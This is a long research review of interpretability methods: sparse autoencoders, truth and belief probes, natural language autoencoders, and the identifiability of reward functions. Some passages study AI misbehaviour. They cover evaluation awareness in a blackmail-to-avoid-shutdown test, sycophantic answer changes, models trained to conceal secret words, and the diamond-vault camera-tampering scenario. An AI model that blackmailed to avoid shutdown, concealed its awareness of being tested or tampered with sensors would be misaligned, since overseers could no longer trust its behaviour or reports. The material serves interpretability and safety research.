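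*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) reports an extreme case of too many active units. The experiment used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight present on average. Some features were nested, meaning that one appeared only when another did, as "dog" implies "animal". For two nested features, theory predicts that the best dictionary has one unit for the broader feature and another for their combined direction.

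None of the 200 SAEs found all the features or merged two of them as the theory predicts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in the best of the ten settings only 3.6% of features had their own unit with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time for one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method covered all 165 planned settings, and the best reached 4.6%.

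Plascencia tested only the basic ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and its codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. About 75 to 123 units were active at once, counting even very weak ones, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many active units, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the directions are right. The result is strong evidence of a problem with this older design, but much weaker evidence about SAEs that enforce a small L0.

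### Random dictionaries on real activations

Besides measuring reconstruction, researchers usually check whether people or language models can describe what activates a unit, whether single units predict labels, and whether editing units changes the model's answers as intended. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these checks prove by training SAEs whose directions were partly random.

One baseline kept the dictionary fixed at random directions and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's directions and trained the dictionary. A "soft-frozen" version let the dictionary directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is measured using one unit at a time. The editing score is higher when an edit changes only the intended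 fact, for example when the model's answer for Paris's country changes to Japan but its answer for the language spoken there remains French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, one language model wrote a description of each unit, and another used that description to predict which texts would activate the unit. The second model's predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

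Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues' statement that the baselines match the trained SAEs is therefore a little too strong.

The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting point, so a dictionary direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with one. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, it can reach only about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69 under that limit, but the editing score was still 0.68.

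With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will fit a given label by chance. High scores on these checks are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary matches the model's features, unless the SAE clearly beats baselines like these. TopK had an advantage on artificial features but not on this test, where its partly random versions also scored close to the trained one.

### Whether repeated runs find the same features

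If two SAEs trained on the same activations find different features, a researcher has little reason to treat either set as the model's own. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. The SAEs were trained on activations from Pythia-160M, and each had 4,096 units, with 40 active per input. After matching the units of each pair of SAEs, they measured the cosine between matched directions and the overlap in active units, which is the share of units active in either SAE that were active in both.

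| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine between runs | Overlap in active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with signed strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Signed, with a penalty on similar directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Same, with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On real activations, the SAE with the lowest error was the least reproducible. But on artificial data with random feature directions, the same design had the lowest error and almost perfect agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training causes the remaining difficulty on real activations, since the more powerful encoder is clearly able to represent good codes.

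They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs rebuild every input with a small error.
- The directions of the units active on any two typical inputs are nearly at right angles to one another.
- Units appear in sufficiently varied combinations.
- The strengths vary enough within each combination.

With everything else fixed, the difference between the SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, so better reconstruction helps when the other conditions hold. Neither dictionary in the two-feature example satisfies the theorem's conditions. The true dictionary has directions at right angles but a large error, while the tilted one has a smaller error but a cosine of 0.89 between its two directions.

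Even two identical dictionaries can produce different codes, because some dictionaries can rebuild the same activations from different sets of units. If L0 is too low, two SAEs may agree only because they have learned the same mixture of features.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction came close to the reference early, but only 2% of units had a close match in the reference (a cosine of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder) at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. One unit from a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, while its nearest counterpart in the reference responded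 to mathematical expressions and code.

The proportion of close matches was still rising at 50 million tokens, so some of the mismatch probably comes from too little training data. The study doesn't include a second 500-million-token SAE with a different seed, so we can't tell how close 29% is to the best possible figure.

Some unstable units may also belong to a stable group. Ghosh and colleagues describe a June 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues in which units that changed with the random seed clustered in subspaces that stayed the same. Suppose three units in one SAE span the same three-dimensional subspace as three different units in another. Both SAEs have then found the same place where the model stores something, but they divide it into different features. That group meets the linear grade of recovery but not the one-to-one grade. This may be the right result for a circular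 feature such as the days of the week, since a circle has no natural pair of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable units carried little information for reconstruction or prediction, so they may matter less than one would expect from their number.

### Recovered features that never activate

A unit can have the right direction in the dictionary and still fail to respond to the feature, because the encoder determines when a unit is active. Bal tested this by presenting one feature at a time to the small network described above, switching off the matching unit and measuring the change in the network's output. If the unit was inactive on all 500 inputs containing the feature, Bal called the match causally inert.

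In a second training run with the same recovery threshold, an unsigned cosine of 0.90, the SAE with four active units recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches were inert. With 13 active units, it recovered 18, of which three were inert. Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of recovered features were inert. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 best matches were inert, but only one of those 17 had met the threshold. The second run gives a fairer estimate of 9–17%.

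Both inert matches in the better SAE had the same cause. The network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions along one axis, and had done the same with another pair. The SAE learned one unit for each axis. Because a unit's strength couldn't be negative, the unit on the first axis was active for feature 1 but never for feature 8. Bal's recovery measure ignored sign, so it counted the unit as a match for both features.

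A measure that accounted for sign would have detected this without any intervention, and SAEs with signed strengths, like those of Nelson and colleagues, could represent both features with one unit. But the case shows that a unit can be used to steer a network through a feature that monitoring the unit would miss. Someone watching the unit would never see feature 8, though forcing the unit's strength below zero would make the network behave as if feature 8 were present.

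Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts chosen by hand. The SAE recovered seven, one of which was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. More worryingly, a handful of units were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

### Uses that don't need a unique dictionary

Many uses of SAEs don't require the dictionary to match the model's own features. A company that wants to flag a certain kind of text can train a classifier on SAE units and measure its accuracy on new text. The four SAE designs in the Pythia comparison differed a lot in reproducibility, but probes on their units were all about 91% accurate. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on much less data often did about as well on probing as the reference SAE, even though most of their units had no close match in it.

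SAEs can also suggest hypotheses. A researcher who notices that a unit is active on legal threats can test that hypothesis by intervening on the model, and it doesn't matter much if another SAE would have suggested a slightly different one.

Steering is more sensitive to a bad dictionary. Raising a mixed unit adds several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occurred in the model's training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this explains some of the disappointing results of SAE-based steering. A claim that a particular unit is the model's feature for deception depends even more on a good dictionary, because it is about the model and not only the unit's usefulness.

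Zhou and Klindt's experiment with sparse regression suggests that sparsity could still make such claims possible. It is still uncertain whether the SAEs people actually train on language models make good use of sparsity.

### Testing SAEs without the true features

Researchers could look for signs of a mixed dictionary without knowing the true features. Its advantage depends on how often features occur together, so changing those frequencies should change which SAE reconstructs better. In the two-feature example, the dictionary with both units tilted has lower error than the true dictionary only when both features are present on more than 24% of inputs. At 10%, its error is 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the true dictionary.

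Researchers could try this on a language model by training several SAEs on ordinary text and then comparing them, without further training, on text that breaks up familiar combinations. This could be legal language in recipes, or French text about subjects covered mostly in English in the model's training data. Every SAE would probably do worse on such text, so the ranking at each L0 would matter more than the errors. If the SAE that did best on ordinary text no longer ranked first, part of its advantage had probably come from mixing.

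A second test would use features already located by intervention, such as the directions for the squares in OthelloGPT. Researchers could train many SAEs on this network, with different designs, seeds and values of L0, and include the random baselines. They would check whether the SAEs with lower reconstruction error at each L0 contained more of the known directions with the correct sign, and whether editing the matching units changed the predicted moves in the same way as editing the known directions.

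If SAEs with lower error also recovered the known directions better above a certain L0, reconstruction would be a reasonable criterion in that range. Otherwise, there would be little reason to trust it on a language model, where nobody can check recovery. Because the known directions aren't a complete list of what the network uses, the test could show that an SAE had missed a feature, but not that its other units were wrong.

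## What a probe for beliefs can recover

A researcher who probes OthelloGPT for the colour of a square can check the result against the board. A probe for beliefs is harder to check, partly because "belief" needs a definition. Here, it means an internal state that both tracks how likely something is and affects the model's output through later computation.

### Evidence that is right 80% of the time

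Even a perfect predictor can represent only what can be inferred from the text. Suppose a fact z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the text contains one report that matches z 80% of the time. The predictor can represent the posterior probability that z = +1, which is 0.8 after a report of +1 and 0.2 after a report of −1. It can't represent z itself, because the report may be wrong.

To minimise squared error, a probe for z should output the average value of z given the report. After a report of +1, this is 0.8·(+1) + 0.2·(−1) = 0.6, and after a report of −1 it is −0.6. The remaining variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so R² is 0.36. No probe, linear or not, can do better with this evidence. A linear probe for the posterior could still have an R² of 1 on the same activations.

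More independent reports raise the limit. The table gives the R² of a linear probe for z on two scales, because activations may be linear in the posterior probability or in its log odds.

| Reports, each 80% reliable | R² from the probability | R² from the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The middle column is also the best any probe can do, because the best guess at z is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that z = +1.

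A low R² for a fact is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a belief about it. A fairer test compares the probe's score with that of an ideal observer of the same text, as in Jerpelea's experiment. A score above the observer's would mean the probe was using some other information about the labels.

### What is true and what people say is true

A probe can also score perfectly and still track the wrong variable. Let t be whether a statement is true and s whether a typical person would say it is true, each coded as +1 or −1. Researchers can label only statements they are sure about, and on those t and s nearly always agree. If the activations contain both, a probe that outputs

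a·t + (1 − a)·s

fits the labels perfectly for every value of a. The choice of a matters only when people are wrong. If t = +1 and s = −1, the output is 2a − 1, which can have either sign.

The usual penalty on large weights sets a according to how strongly the model stores t and s, regardless of which one tracks the truth. If the model stores t at strength α and s at strength β, the smallest weights that fit the labels give a = α²/(α² + β²). When the model stores s three times as strongly as t, a is 0.1 and the output is −0.8, so the probe's answer matches the people's.

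Storing s strongly should help a language model predict text, since people write what they think is true. The truth also affects text in other ways, such as through experimental results or program output, so a good predictor may well represent both s and the truth.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans might tamper with the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow.

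One possible remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would fit those answers equally well.

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
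- The human simulator takes only the video and the plan from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss as long as people can tell what happened. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

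This is a deliberate worst case. Christiano and colleagues said they had no argument to rule out training finding the human simulator, but they didn't predict that it would. A linear probe is also too simple to work out what a person would conclude, so it could act as a human simulator only if the network had already computed that conclusion. This is more likely in a model trained on human writing than in one trained on video.

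### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one option is to use logic instead. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do this.

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average of each group so that the probe can't simply read the added word.
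3. Train a linear probe, followed by a function that turns its output into a probability, to give each version a probability of being true. Call these p₊ and p₋. The loss is (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (The loss doesn't indicate which end of the probe's scale means "true", so they used whichever gave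 the higher accuracy.)

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't single out truth. For any property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe can output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected loss, one can construct from any probe another with the same loss value that sorts the questions in any way one likes.

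The theorems don't establish whether a linear probe can compute such a property, or whether training would find it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film review prompts given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS was meant to identify whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance, and many training runs separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly.

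This result is odd because the added word is the same in both versions of a question, but the CCS loss requires the probe's output to reverse between them. The probe must therefore have read the product of the added word and the answer, much like z1·z2 in the two-coin example, and that product must have been linearly readable from the model's activations.

In a more realistic test, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt, rather than anything as sophisticated as a representation of her beliefs.

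Adding more rules of logic might not help much. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained on internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own.

### Why training produces a truth direction

Most newer truth probes use labels, and they work fairly well on simple facts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a set of news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions that annotators labelled with certainty were false. If falsehoods were independent, two mentions would both be false 0.044% of the time, but for pairs from the same article the figure was 0.09%. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict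 the next statement slightly better.

One test of this idea used sequences of four tokens, each made up of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Both attributes were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both were random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model can lower its loss on the last token by representing whether the attributes are correct or random. The reduction equals the entropy of that yes-or-no variable, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

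At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. A linear probe for truth began to work only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model became less confident about the second attribute in false sequences. In this setting, lowering the loss made the truth variable linearly readable, as the optimistic view predicts.

But "true" in this experiment means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If the same mechanism operates in real text, a popular misconception would count as true, so the resulting direction could be closer to s than to t.

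Ravfogel and colleagues also studied Llama 3 8B, using facts about which languages people speak. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The model assigned about 4.6 times less probability to the correct answer in the next statement after two false statements than after two true ones. Pushing the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. For these simple facts, the direction satisfies both parts of the definition of belief reasonably well.

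### Where truth probes fail

Probes for truth can fail on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but from layers 4 to 10 they got almost every negated statement backwards. The error disappeared in the middle layers. The early probes were probably detecting whether two things, such as Paris and France, belong together. To represent the truth of a sentence containing "not", the network has to multiply that association by −1, which takes more layers.

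Probes for truth can also fail when the model is under social pressure. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its original answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

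The probes also scored about 0.55 on a dataset in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements in this dataset as lies, because those statements went against the user's request. A perfect probe for plain truth should therefore score close to 0, and a perfect probe for compliance close to 1.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues interpret as evidence for a general truth direction. But a probe that ranks true statements higher in one dataset and lower in another can't simply be tracking truth. It may be tracking something closer to whether a statement is what the situation calls for. In steering tests, pushing activations along narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly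 worse. The general direction may therefore fail the second part of the definition, which requires that the model use the state.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested more directly whether models use the information a probe recovers. They gave models questions set in worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, although the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time. They then removed the direction associated with the answer from one model's activations on ordinary questions. With that direction removed, swapping cause and effect in a question changed the model's predictions 96% less, as measured by KL divergence. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

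So the model uses that direction for something, but moving the activations along it didn't reliably change the model's answers. Copying the whole activation vector from a matching common-sense question instead corrected 57% of the wrong answers, which suggests the probe had found only part of what determines the answer. It is also unclear whether we should call the probe's result the model's belief, since it may represent a fictional world that someone else described.

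*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. The paper keeps only questions for which all five of the assistant's sampled answers are correct. This filter is sensible for testing lie detectors, but it removes every case in which the model is sincerely wrong, so the test can't distinguish a probe for the model's belief from a probe for the truth.

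*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may instead track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers fitted a probe before a user's second message and then left it unchanged. The probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. The model may have changed its belief, or the probe may have been tracking the answer all along.

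Comparing a probe's ratings with those it gives on an unaltered model can catch some of the probe's errors. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used truth probes to measure whether models believed false facts that researchers had implanted by prompting or fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, the probes rated the implanted facts as largely true. In chat conversations, they also rated the same falsehoods highly in the unaltered model, so those ratings are weak evidence of belief.

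### Variables that any good predictor must share

A more hopeful argument is that some facts leave so much evidence that every good predictor has to represent them. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some data but may explain it with different hidden variables. They split the data into two parts, X1 and X2, and call a variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

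- Mediation: given the variable's value, X1 provides no further information about X2.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to determine the variable, and so is X2 alone.

Let Λ be the first agent's natural latent, and let M be whatever the second agent uses to explain the connection between X1 and X2. If M meets the mediation condition, Λ is a function of M. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means we can calculate Λ from X1 or from X2, and the two results always agree. Mediation means X1 and X2 are independent given M, so the two results are also independent given M. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so M fixes the value of Λ.

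If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable is a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions about the agents, the two conditions are necessary for such a guarantee.

The 80% example shows when this applies. With only two reports, z meets the mediation condition, but neither report determines it. With 50 reports split into two groups of 25, the majority in each group is right more than 99.9% of the time, so z is very nearly a natural latent. Many everyday concepts are like this; for example, most parts of a tree are enough to show that it is a tree.

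Wentworth and Lorell also expect that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts of the data. Unlike the translation result, this expectation is not a theorem.

The theorem allows any function between two natural latents, so they need only match at the loosest grade of recovery, and a linear probe could still fail. The theorem also applies least to the most important facts in the vault. If someone has tampered with the camera perfectly, the video no longer determines where the diamond is, so the diamond's position isn't redundant across the video and the rest of the evidence.

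### Reconstructing activations through English

All these probes look for a variable that a researcher has chosen in advance. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need one, and it seems to count against the idea that better reconstruction hides the variables that interpretability researchers look for. In an NLA, one language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair to minimise squared reconstruction error, with no reward for accurate or insightful explanations.

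Both models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise texts by describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then fine-tuned both models on these summaries. After fine-tuning, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 60–80%, while a penalty kept the verbaliser's output close to its original style.

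NLA explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. In three Claude models, scores rose on five tests of information the researchers expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test. The tests also don't show that NLAs find anything hidden, since a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

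The work on evaluation awareness is more relevant to beliefs. A model may represent that it is being tested without saying so, which makes safety tests less reliable. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't, and it never wrote that the situation looked artificial, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

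To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. Two ordinary coding sessions (4%) met this criterion, both about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output never mentioned a test.

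Nobody can observe the model's belief, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have. Pushing the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations in the main experiment. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something like the belief. However, it isn't a calibrated probability, and on the blackmail evaluation it detected awareness less often than the model's outputs expressed it.

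Other methods supported some of the individual explanations. When a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate analysis that traces the influence of SAE features supported this.

In another case, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and added the resulting change to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations, which suggests that the explanation had captured a state the model was using. A similar edit to change a poem's rhyme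 from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

### Whether NLAs count against the thesis

The explanations also contain many false claims. They often include made-up details of the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes, especially recurring ones, more than specific details.

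Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a problem with the objective itself. A text can identify an activation even if it describes it wrongly, just as a wrong but distinctive nickname can identify a person.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured the problem on a published NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The explanations reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives one at a time, only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened reconstruction. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

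Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed a private code in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of this code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But translating a false claim preserves its content, so this check could miss a code made of such claims.

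Even so, NLAs are evidence against the strongest form of the thesis, because their explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. The training loss alone doesn't explain this. In some early runs without the initial fine-tuning on summaries, the explanations turned into garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve. The summaries and the style penalty keep the explanations close to ordinary English, much as near-isometry or interventions restrict the possible solutions in identifiability theory. Within that restriction, better reconstruction can favour better explanations.

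Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen3-8B could reveal things that the model can't or won't report. The model was usually better at judging when a book was written, or a writer's native language, from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself, so the explanations brought out information that the model had but couldn't easily report. They also often revealed secret words that researchers had trained models to conceal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a related method to reveal such words in most of the models they tested.

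Averaged over twelve training runs, every score that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply during the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at dating books and at naming a technique the model might have used on a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations dropped details that had little effect on reconstruction to make room for details that had more. This would match the example of the signal and the nuisance, where a code with limited room kept whatever had the most variance. If so, the decline should be smaller with longer explanations, or with a reconstruction error that gives extra weight to the directions a researcher cares about. Until someone tests this, reconstruction error is a poor way to choose when to stop training. On these runs, choosing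 by reconstruction error would have meant using a late checkpoint instead of an earlier one that was better at dating books.

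## What can be read of a model's goals

A model that represents a safety test as a test might behave well or cheat, depending on its goals. A goal here means an internal state that ranks outcomes and steers the model's choices toward the higher-ranked ones across many situations. Editing a belief should change how the model tries to reach an outcome, while editing a goal should change which outcome it tries to reach.

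### Causes in the data and causes in the model

Most of the theorems so far are about causes in the world. A goal, if a model has one, is a cause inside the model, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. A language model could linearly represent the goals of every character in a novel, because those goals help predict the text, without having any of them itself.

In some ways a model is easier to study than the world. Researchers know its weights, so they know exactly how activations turn into outputs, whereas the mixing function behind natural data is unknown. They can also set any activation to any value and rerun the same input as often as they like.

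The theorems that require one intervention per factor assume that each intervention changes only one factor. A researcher can change one neuron at a time, but a network may spread a goal over thousands of neurons that also do other things. To change the goal alone, the researcher must already know how the network stores it.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

An alternative is to infer the goal from behaviour, which the field of reward learning aims to do. It describes goals as reward functions. An agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′ receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, and an optimal agent maximises its expected return.

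Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. Over a whole run, every state after the first adds its discounted Φ when the agent enters it and subtracts the same amount when the agent moves on. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so every plan's return shifts by the same amount and the best plan doesn't change.

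For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its charger, and γ is 0.9. It can go there through a hallway, detour through the kitchen, or stay in the kitchen forever. Suppose also that Φ is 20 in the kitchen and zero everywhere else.

| Plan | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Return under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, charger | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 9 |
| Kitchen, hallway, charger | 0, 0, 10 | 18, −20, 10 | 8.1 |
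| Stay in the kitchen | 0, 0, 0, … | 18, −2, −2, … | 0 |

Someone who read the shaped rewards might conclude that the robot's main goal was to enter the kitchen. At this discount, both reward functions describe the same preferences, but they no longer do if the discount changes. With γ at 0.5 and the rewards unchanged, the hallway is still the best choice under the original rewards, with a return of 5. Under the shaped rewards, staying in the kitchen has a return of 16, so a robot that maximised them would never recharge.

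*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such an ambiguity matters. The data are good enough for a given purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. The robot's behaviour at γ = 0.9 is therefore enough to predict its behaviour in the same building at γ = 0.9, but not at 0.5.

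Another of their transformations changes how reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Suppose a door opens onto one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 5 for each room produces the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 10, because the average is the same. If someone locks one of the rooms, the two sets of rewards may produce different behaviour.

Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value without changing an agent's behaviour. This limits safety testing. If an agent knows that its test environment has no internet connection, its behaviour there reveals nothing about how much reward it would assign to getting online. A test can avoid this problem if it convinces the agent that there is a connection.

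We can learn somewhat more from imperfect agents. Skalse and colleagues also consider Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·A), where A is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. In the example, the hallway's expected return is 0.9 higher than the kitchen's, so with β = 1 the robot takes the hallway 71% of the time. If we already know β, we can use the frequency of the mistake to work out how much the robot gains by avoiding it. We can't do this without knowing β, because a robot with all its rewards doubled and a β of 0.5 would behave identically.

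### Goals and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how serious this last problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. If the robot always takes the hallway, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

- a rational planner, with a reward for whatever the robot does
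- a planner that always picks the worst option, with a penalty for whatever the robot does
- a planner that ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine, with any reward function.

More observations can't distinguish between these pairs, since every pair fits the robot's behaviour in every state. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that pairs like these are almost as simple as any explanation can be, because specifying them takes little more than describing the behaviour. A sensible explanation, in which the robot wants to charge and occasionally gets lost, may well be more complicated.

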